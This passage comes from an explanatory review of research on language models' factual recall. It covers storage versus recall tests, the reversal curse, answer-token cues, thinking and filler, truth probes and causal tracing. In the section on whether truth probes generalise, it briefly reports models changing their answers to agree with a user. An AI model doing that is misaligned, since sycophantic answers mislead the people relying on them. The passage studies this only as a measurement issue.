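They count a fact as stored if $g(q)$ exceeds 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with source text. They count it as known if $g(q)$ exceeds 0.5 for all four ordinary questions, direct and reverse. They always run the storage test with the model's thinking turned off, since a model that reasons might work out a fact it had not stored. Together the two definitions produce five profiles, and the table gives the share of facts in each for three of the models.

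| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

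They call missing knowledge "encoding failure". The strongest models they tested, which newer ones have since overtaken, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, these models had stored but could not recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With thinking, that share fell to 11–12%. Recall failures made up about three quarters of the facts that GPT-5 still did not know with thinking, and almost nine tenths for Gemini 3 Pro.

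Larger models did better mainly because they had stored more facts. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), missing knowledge fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures rose because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

Rare facts show a similar pattern. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Earlier researchers usually blamed errors about obscure facts on limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues argue that strong models now make these errors mostly because recall fails, and that recall is the bottleneck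 for factual accuracy in general.

### How much the test itself contributes

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model passed any question with probability 90%, independently of the others and with or without source text, the first rule would count 99% of facts as stored and the second would count 66% as known. The model would seem to have a serious recall problem even though source text made no difference to it. Real questions about one fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller. The difference in definitions also inflates the contrast between rare and popular facts, because slightly harder questions lower the count much more under the stricter rule. Calderon and colleagues checked that their findings hold at thresholds other than 0.5, but changing the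 threshold does not remove the difference between requiring any pass and requiring all.

Rewording a question made no significant difference across 104 statistical tests, but the question's direction mattered. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. Someone who asks only direct questions would therefore see recall failures about half as often as the headline figure suggests.

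Even so, those recall failures affect about 16% of all the facts, while GPT-5 had not stored about 5%. Thinking raises its success on direct questions by 12 points, to about 95% of stored facts, which makes recall failures on those questions about as common as missing facts in this model. Recall is clearly the main problem when a model answers without thinking or when the question is reversed.

The source text may also help models guess. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and although they never contain the answer, they narrow the possible answers. The model that selected the facts was instructed to avoid obvious answers, such as South Africa after a statement that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg. But the same instructions list "tennis player" as an excellent choice where the text has just introduced Liam Broady as a British professional, and a model could get that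 right by guessing among a few popular sports.

Given the same passages, the smallest Gemma model passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't guess most of the answers from the text. A strong model guesses better, so one useful control would be to give it passages about events later than its training data, where it could only guess.

"Stored" here means only that the information is in the model's parameters. A model may have memorised just the sentence that states a fact, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's Lincoln example, so passing the storage test doesn't show that a better question could retrieve the fact.

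The percentages also do not describe facts in general, because the facts in WikiProfile come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training. Calderon and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other sources.

The study also does not cover overstatement. Its prompts asked for the answer alone, leaving no room to hedge, and its grades exclude the few responses that attempted no answer.

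### Questions asked backwards

Reverse questions are hard because a model that learns a fact in one order may be unable to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 paraphrases. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could name the composer from the title in 96.7% of tests, but could give the description from the name in only 0.1%. When the name came first, the model scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse, where it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. The same models can answer in both directions when the fact is in the prompt.

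The effect is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Tom Cruise. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Llama models had the same asymmetry, although they lacked the training to avoid personal information that GPT-4 may have had.

Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a recall failure. In their multiple-choice tests, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to produce it in one.

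That inference is weaker than it looks, because a multiple-choice question shows the model the answer. If "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can choose it by recalling that the band's bassist was Bobby Paterson, which requires only the forward link from band to bassist.

Other work suggests that the backward link is often absent. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training only on forward statements leaves the weights for the reverse link at zero. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse. They found that a model learns to answer in reverse only if training makes it predict the entity that the reverse question asks for, and that the two directions look like separate entries in its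 activations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training on both word orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

So a failed reverse question is a recall failure only in a loose sense, because the model has the fact but may have stored no link from the bassist to the band. A diagnosis should include the direction in which the model can produce the fact.

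In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model for a specialist domain cut its accuracy on open trivia questions from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady. The model may well have kept the trivia facts but lost access to them. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the multiple-choice benchmarks ask about different facts as well as showing the answers.

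### One token of the answer

A person with a word on the tip of the tongue can often find it after hearing its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar cue by placing the first token of the correct answer at the start of the response. The model then continued with greedy decoding. If a model splits "Honolulu" into "Hon" and "olulu", for example, it would be given "Hon" and have to supply the rest. The main results exclude single-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer.

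The tests covered 16 openly available models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of a model's errors, and at least 40% for all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of their errors. It also made some correct answers wrong, about 4–5% of them in the largest model of each family.

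On a further set of questions in seven languages, providing the first token of the answer raised accuracy for every model in every language, though least in Russian and Arabic. In Russian, the first token is often a single letter, which reveals little about the answer. Cues seem to help more when they reveal more, as one would expect if the models were partly guessing.

Several controls show that starting the answer for the model doesn't help in itself. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. A plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7–15 points in two Llama models, and a neutral opening ("Given the question, my answer is") made almost no difference in the one model tested. But these controls don't rule out guessing, because only the correct token carries information about the correct answer. For example, someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with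 "P" could guess Paris.

Sok and colleagues therefore also counted how many answers in a dataset share each first token. If the cue worked by giving answers away, tokens that belong to a single answer should help most. They examined questions where none of the model's own likely first tokens could lead to the correct answer's first token, and compared the cue with the best result from trying all those likely tokens. The cue's advantage was about 8 points for unique tokens and 10 to 16 points for tokens shared by 2 to 20 answers. This is evidence against simple guessing, but it is not decisive, because a token shared by twenty answers may still give away the right one if, for example, the question asks for a city that has hosted the Olympics and only one of the twenty has.

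The most careful control pairs questions of the same type, such as two about places. The model is given the correct first token for each question and, separately, the first token of the other question's answer, which is wrong here. The researchers matched the pairs so that the model had initially given the two tokens similar probabilities. Either token changed the model's answer to most questions. But the four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

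So the models hold some information about the right answer beyond its type and initial probability, though the amount may be small. If a model always recognised the correct start on some questions and chose at random on the rest, a preference of 60–67% would mean recognition on only 20–33% of all questions. The preference also can't show whether a particular corrected error was a recall failure or the correction was a good guess.

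Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with sampled reasoning, which gives the model no hint. For the two Llama models, 77% and 62% of the errors that the cue corrected were on questions that the model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts with reasoning, compared with 59% and 47% of all errors. Sok and colleagues treat at least one correct answer in 16 as a sign that the model has stored the fact, and they attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. However, Calderon and colleagues' storage test uses source text, excludes thinking and requires a majority of correct answers. One success in 16 is a much easier standard and lets in more lucky guesses. The overlap supports the recall explanation for many of the errors, but the 40–49% of errors that the cue corrects in most models are still a mixture of recall failures and other errors.

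Without the correct answer, the models could rarely find the right start. The researchers had the 8-billion-parameter Llama model begin its answer with each of 36 letters and digits in turn, then choose among the resulting answers using its own probabilities. A correct answer was among the candidates for 64% of the questions. But the model usually chose the start it would have used anyway, as a strong false association would make it do, so accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%.

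### Time to think

When a model finds the right answer by thinking, it has received no hint, so the information must have come from its parameters. It may have recalled the fact, inferred it from other facts or made a lucky guess.

In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but did not know directly, and less than 20% of the facts it had not stored. They take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly aids recall. A model could also infer a fact without having stored it. For example, it could reason that Oasis probably played its first show at the Boardwalk, because the band formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands. The evidence does point towards recall, but a stored fact may have failed just one of the four ordinary questions, by a small margin, so it often needed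 a smaller improvement to count as recovered.

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced the gap between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Some of the recoveries might be luck if thinking only made answers more varied, so Calderon and colleagues checked how consistently the models answered correctly. Models trained to think answered correctly more consistently after thinking, which added variety alone could not cause. The Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more parameters were only prompted to reason step by step. With the prompt, they answered more questions correctly at least occasionally, but fewer reliably. A correct answer after thinking is therefore weaker evidence of a stored fact in such models.

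Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked why thinking helps models answer questions that need no reasoning steps. They tested three models with thinking on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. With thinking on, more questions had at least one correct answer, in some cases nearly twice as many. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, one of their two datasets, need only a single step, and the more complex ones did not benefit more from thinking. Thinking is therefore unlikely to help mainly by breaking questions into parts.

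Part of the benefit of thinking doesn't depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse. With its own thinking, the model reached 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so filler may account for most of the gain on a single attempt, though it never matched real thinking over many attempts.

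Filler is attractive for diagnosis because it contains no hints or reasoning steps. In one example, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but after filler it gave the correct year, 2018. A guess that is off by one year could become right by luck, so the averages are better evidence than this example.

The content of the thinking helps too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had written while thinking, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking turned off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model had first answered Jitari Malla. With its own list of the other kings in the prompt, it correctly answered Birendra, but with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both datasets, the lists of facts worked better than filler, even when the researchers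 removed every mention of the answer. They call this factual priming. The list of kings also narrows the possible answers, much as source text does, but the model produced the list itself.

The facts a model writes while thinking can also be wrong. The researchers had a model with web search check the facts in all 100 attempts at each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the attempts with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The difference shrank but did not disappear. This doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since both could come from the same weak or mistaken association.

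A wrong answer after thinking is poor evidence that the fact is missing, because the model's reasoning may have introduced an error or failed to retrieve the fact. Ma and Hewitt report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that models trained to reason do not do their best reasoning on recall questions unless the prompt tells them to think step by step. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers made its direct recall more reliable without teaching it new facts. In a short test before that training, many of the facts it later recalled would have appeared to be missing.

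## Reading internal states with probes

Cues and extra thinking reveal a stored fact only if the model produces it. Researchers use probes to look for the fact earlier, in the activations the model computes before it answers. If a model outputs "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace while its activations favour "Honolulu", it may have stored the right answer but failed to recall it. Probing requires access to the activations, so researchers use openly available models, most of them small.

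### How to build a probe

Researchers start by putting many questions to the model and marking each answer right or wrong against a reference. For every answer they record the activations at one position in the text and in one layer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is a list of about 4,000 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

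$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit the labels. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers often call a truth direction. Finally, they test the probe on questions they left out of training.

How well a probe works depends a good deal on which token it reads. Earlier studies usually probed the last token of the question or the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", and trained probes at every position. The signal was strong right after the question, faded as the model wrote the surrounding words, and peaked at the answer, "Hartford". Middle and later layers usually worked best.

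On trivia questions, a probe on the assistant version of Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer. The best score computed from the model's outputs reached 0.75. The probe's advantage was smaller for Llama 3 8B, at 0.83 against 0.79. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, instead combined the activations of the tokens the model was least certain about, which also worked better than the uncertainty scores alone.

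### Three things a probe can detect

Studies often describe probes as detecting "what the model knows", but the labels used in training can stand for different things.

| Target | Training label | Obama's birthplace, answered "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer true? | Whether the answer matches the reference | The score should be low for "Chicago" and high for "Honolulu" |
| Can the model answer this question? | Whether the model's usual answer is right | The score should be low, whichever answer the user sees |
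| Has the model met this entity? | Whether the model gets other facts about the entity right | The score should be high |

A probe at the end of the question can't detect whether a particular answer is true, because the model hasn't generated an answer yet. The probe gives the same score whether the model then samples Chicago or Honolulu.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how language models recognize entities. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only on known entities, such as "LeBron James", and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the invented player "Wilson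 Brown". A known-entity feature would very likely be active for Obama, but that wouldn't show whether the model has stored his birthplace.

The three targets are easy to confuse because they are correlated. Cheang and colleagues sorted Llama-3-8B's answers by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Only 5% of its answers about the least-viewed subjects were correct, compared with 52% for the most-viewed. A probe that detected only fame would therefore seem fairly good at detecting truth. It would fail on false associations, which also concern famous subjects. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect recall, not truth.

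### Reading the type of error

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether activations contain information about the kind of error a model makes. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained a separate probe for each pattern, using only the activations from the greedy answer.

| Pattern in 30 answers | AUROC across four models |
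|---|---|
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| One right and one wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The probe detects scattered answers well and needs only a single answer to do so, so it takes much less computation than sampling. But it is weak at detecting a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating, such as Chicago. Repeated sampling has the same weakness, so the probe adds little for the errors that most need a second method.

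Orgad and colleagues also used the probe trained to detect errors to choose the best of the 30 answers. This raised Mistral's overall accuracy on trivia, arithmetic and a set of pronoun puzzles. The gains reached 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, such as those that the model mostly got wrong but sometimes got right. Part of that gain comes from how the questions were grouped, because when the most common answer is wrong, choosing a different one cannot lower accuracy. They concluded that a model can encode which answer is right and still keep producing a wrong one.

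### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues made this conclusion measurable in *Inside-Out*. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher $K$, the share of answer pairs ranked correctly, than every external score does.

The first two external scores were the probability of the answer and that probability adjusted for length. The third was the probability the model gave to "correct" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe.

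One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for six candidate answers, except the length-adjusted score.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
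| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. When candidates are scored by the probability of the answer, "Volvo" scores above every wrong candidate except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so $K$ is 3/8. When the model judges the candidates, "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong ones and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores above two. A tie counts as a loss, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe gets all eight pairs right. $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, so it is 1 for the probe even though the probe's highest score is 0.465 and a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

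The full study covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these topics because each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. They generated one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question, and another model graded them. In 64% of cases, the reference answer was not among these answers, so they added it.

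The internal score beat all three external ones for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, the same as between a $K$ of 0.5 and one of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was correct. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but almost never generates.

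The gap in $K$ makes less difference to the answers a user could get. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised that to 22.3%, and choosing by the probe's score raised it to 23.7%. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in $K$, choosing by probability gave 23.2% and choosing by the probe's score gave 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's average to 32.0%, but a user wouldn't have the reference answer.

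### Whether truth probes generalise

A probe is of little use for diagnosis if it works only on questions like those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but the measure also counted a probe as successful if it sorted answers backwards. A score computed from output probabilities, which needs no training, usually did as well. The probes that beat this score were mostly trained and tested on datasets that call on the same skill, such as retrieving facts. Orgad and colleagues inferred that models encode truth in several separate ways.

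Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a similar result with seven datasets. Most of the probes' directions had little in common, and training on six datasets did not produce a good probe for the seventh. Here too, probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but not between those sets and the ones on biology and mathematics. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, reports that probes trained on simple statements generalise well to question answering, and that more capable models encode truth more consistently when a statement is negated.

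The choice of layer explains some of the disagreement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC of almost zero on the second, so they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds. The early probes may have detected whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". A probe that detects association would also make the mistake that matters here, by scoring a false statement that links Obama to Chicago as true.

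Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe's failure to transfer shows only that training picked up a specialised one. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any of these worked on the others, but were close to chance at detecting answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them.

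They also question the geometric evidence. The usual measure of similarity between directions treats all 8,192 dimensions of this model's activations alike, but the activations vary along fewer than 100. A measure that takes this into account predicted transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the usual one. Two directions can therefore look unrelated by the usual measure and still rank answers in nearly the same order.

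The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues trained their general probe on examples of every type, whereas Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training. One direction can fit all the known types even if no one can find it from only a few of them. The dispute matters less for closed-book questions, since probes tend to transfer between sets of factual questions. But that transfer doesn't prove that the probes detect truth, because a proxy such as fame would transfer just as well.

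### From readable to known

The easiest objection to answer is that a probe may score well because it learned the facts itself during training. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data, and for questions about spouses they also removed reversed versions of the same marriage. A linear probe can't learn who is married to the person in a test question by training on other people's marriages.

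Proxies in the question are harder to exclude. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder received only the question, not Llama's activations. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on the activations. Llama was good at some subjects and bad at others, so recognising the subject was almost enough to predict whether it would answer correctly.

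When Seo and colleagues tested on subjects that were absent from the training data, the encoder's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The remaining difference suggests that the activations contain information about the model's own knowledge. But the model's token probabilities did slightly better than the probe, at 0.73, when the prompt asked for a one-word answer.

*Inside-Out* deals well with this problem by comparing answers to the same question, so the subject, the difficulty and the fame of the person are the same for every candidate and can't affect the ranking. Gekhman and colleagues add that a model may represent its uncertainty about one answer without having any idea of the right one, but is much more likely to need to know the fact to rank all the candidates correctly.

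Probes may still rely on proxies in the answer. In 12 models, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to the answer. Some of the probe's verdicts changed. Those that didn't also stayed much the same when the researchers deleted the question and gave the model only its answer. These stable verdicts were more common for obscure entities and for questions that the model tended to get wrong. So if a model has not learned Brenda Johnston's birthplace, a probe's score for the answer "Portland" may depend on that answer alone.

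The training data in *Inside-Out* could lead a probe to learn such a proxy. Every correct example was a greedy answer that matched the reference exactly, and every wrong one was a sample drawn at high temperature. The probe might learn to score names higher when they are written as in the reference database, and the reference answers added to the test are written that way. This can't explain the whole result, since many wrong candidates, such as "BMW", are equally well formed. To measure the effect, one could add a wrong answer from the same database to each question's candidates and count how often the probe ranks it first.

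The information a probe finds may also be available from the model's output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe distinguished the valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" already had an AUROC of 0.89. This difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was always on the "YES" side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

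Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the models' outputs. In a separate test where models wrote conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. They therefore want every claim about probes to include a comparison with output scores and, where the model writes freely, with the visible text.

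A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, though, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. The study also included the model's own judgement of each candidate, which is close to the comparison that Villuri and colleagues ask for. A better objection is that the definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but the study tried only three, none of them trained, while the probe had 2,000 training questions. Training a classifier on a combination of output scores might narrow the gap, particularly for Llama.

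Villuri and colleagues found that a little of the information in a model's internal states is missing from its outputs. On 82 conclusions that a 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, a probe trained on other kinds of argument gave the right verdict 63% of the time. Their tests used logic rather than stored facts, so the hidden share could well differ for closed-book questions.

Even a perfect ranking may show less than the word "knows" suggests, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. To score a candidate, the researchers run the model on the question and the candidate together. The model may then recognise the right answer, as in a multiple-choice test, even if it has stored only a link from the answer to the question and not the reverse.

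The external scores help separate these effects. The model is also given the candidate answer when it judges whether that answer is correct. In the Volvo example, the rise from 3/8 to 5/8 therefore comes from judging an answer rather than producing one. Only the rise from 5/8 to 8/8 requires the activations. Gekhman and colleagues accept this distinction and compare it to understanding a word but being unable to retrieve it.

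A probe may also read information that the model never uses, and testing for this requires changing the model's activations, because the probe's accuracy does not reveal it. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along specialised truth directions, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones. Pushing along the general direction made the model slightly worse, although a probe could read truth from that direction in every domain they tried. The entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found do affect behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made a Gemma 2 chat model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown.

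## Intervening on the computation to tell recall from guesswork

Researchers can test what an answer depends on, which a probe alone can't show, by changing part of the computation and measuring how the answer changes. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". A researcher can block information about Obama's name from reaching the end of the prompt. If the model still favours Chicago, the answer had little to do with Obama. If Chicago loses most of its probability, the answer came from something the model links to the name.

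Simhi and colleagues used one such intervention, steering, to check their labels of known and missing facts. Other interventions replace activations with noise or cut the connection between two positions in the text.

### The path of a recalled fact

When a model recalls a fact about a person, information about that person usually collects at the name, and attention heads then carry it to the final token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. The facts come from MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that transform the activations at each position separately.

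Much of the evidence for this path comes from causal tracing, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It runs the same prompt three times. The first run is normal. In the second, researchers add noise to the name, so that the model can no longer tell who the prompt is about. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original activations at one position in one layer. They then calculate how much of the lost probability comes back:

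$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noised}}}$$

If noise lowers the probability of Honolulu from 60% to 10%, and restoring one set of activations raises it to 40%, then restoring them recovers 60% of the lost probability. For recalled facts, restoring the middle-layer MLP activations at the last token of the name recovers a large share.

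Attention knockout tests the next step by blocking the final token from attending to the name, usually in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measuring how far the answer's probability falls.

The early experiments with both methods used only correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled them.

### Correct answers can be guesses

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, questioned that assumption. When a model correctly completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored where she was born, or it may have assumed that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden.

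To separate these cases, they collected examples of four types of completion from three older models (GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2). They counted an answer as consistent if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. They also looked for three shortcuts: the answer repeats part of the name, the name alone suggests the answer, or the model gives the same answer when "he" or "it" replaces the name.

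| Type | How the researchers selected it | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct and consistent, about a well-known subject, with no sign of a shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" Singapore |
| Heuristic | Consistent, about an invented subject, with one sign of a shortcut | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" Japan |
| Guesswork | Predicted for only one paraphrase, about a little-known subject | "Joseph Clay was originally from" Ohio (correct: Philadelphia) |
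| Generic text | The sentence does not call for a fact | "Benjamin later joined a number of" other |

A heuristic answer is a weak inference that the model makes consistently.

The interventions gave a different result for each type. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Type | Where restoring activations mattered most | Fall in the answer's probability when the name is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name | About 80% |
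| Heuristic | No position stood out | Little or none |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the final token | About 40% |
| Generic text | Late layers at the final token | About 7% |

When Saynova and colleagues mixed equal numbers of examples of recall, heuristics and guesswork, the average result looked like recall, even though two thirds of the examples did not show that pattern when analyzed separately. Averaging over correct answers can therefore make a model seem to recall more than it does.

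They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a standard collection in research on recall. For 510 of them, the model could have used a shortcut. For example, it completed every prompt of the form "[name] is affiliated with the religion of" with "Islam". About 365 facts concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised them. Only about 478, or 40%, were about well-known subjects and free of detectable shortcuts. Correct answers to the other 60% are poor evidence that the model had stored those facts, though it may have stored some of them, since a model can know a fact that it could also have guessed.

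Some of the recall examples may also be guesses. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so a model could guess Thomas Ong's citizenship from his name. Another example says that Shibuya-kei, a style of music, was created in Japan, which a model could guess from the name because Shibuya is a district of Tokyo. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some shortcuts, particularly for subjects that aren't people.

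The types differ in their subjects as well as in how the model reached the answer. The recall examples concern well-known subjects, the guesses concern obscure ones, and the heuristic examples concern invented ones. A small neural network trained on the causal-tracing results could sort new examples into the four types with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance, but some of that accuracy may come from detecting how familiar the subject is.

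The heuristic result is puzzling, because a guess that Hirashima Hideyoshi is Japanese must depend on the name. Even among the examples where a person's name suggested the answer, blocking the name lowered the answer's probability only slightly. This small effect doesn't prove that the name was irrelevant, because the experiment blocked nine layers at a time and the information may have reached the final token through other layers.

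This sorting also has no category for the error about Obama and Chicago. The recall set excludes wrong answers, and the other sets cover only obscure or invented subjects, or no fact at all.

### Errors that rely on the subject

Cheang and colleagues applied a similar intervention to wrong answers. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and took the greedy answer to each. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block.

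Their measure of the change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ is the distribution after the block and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$JS(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

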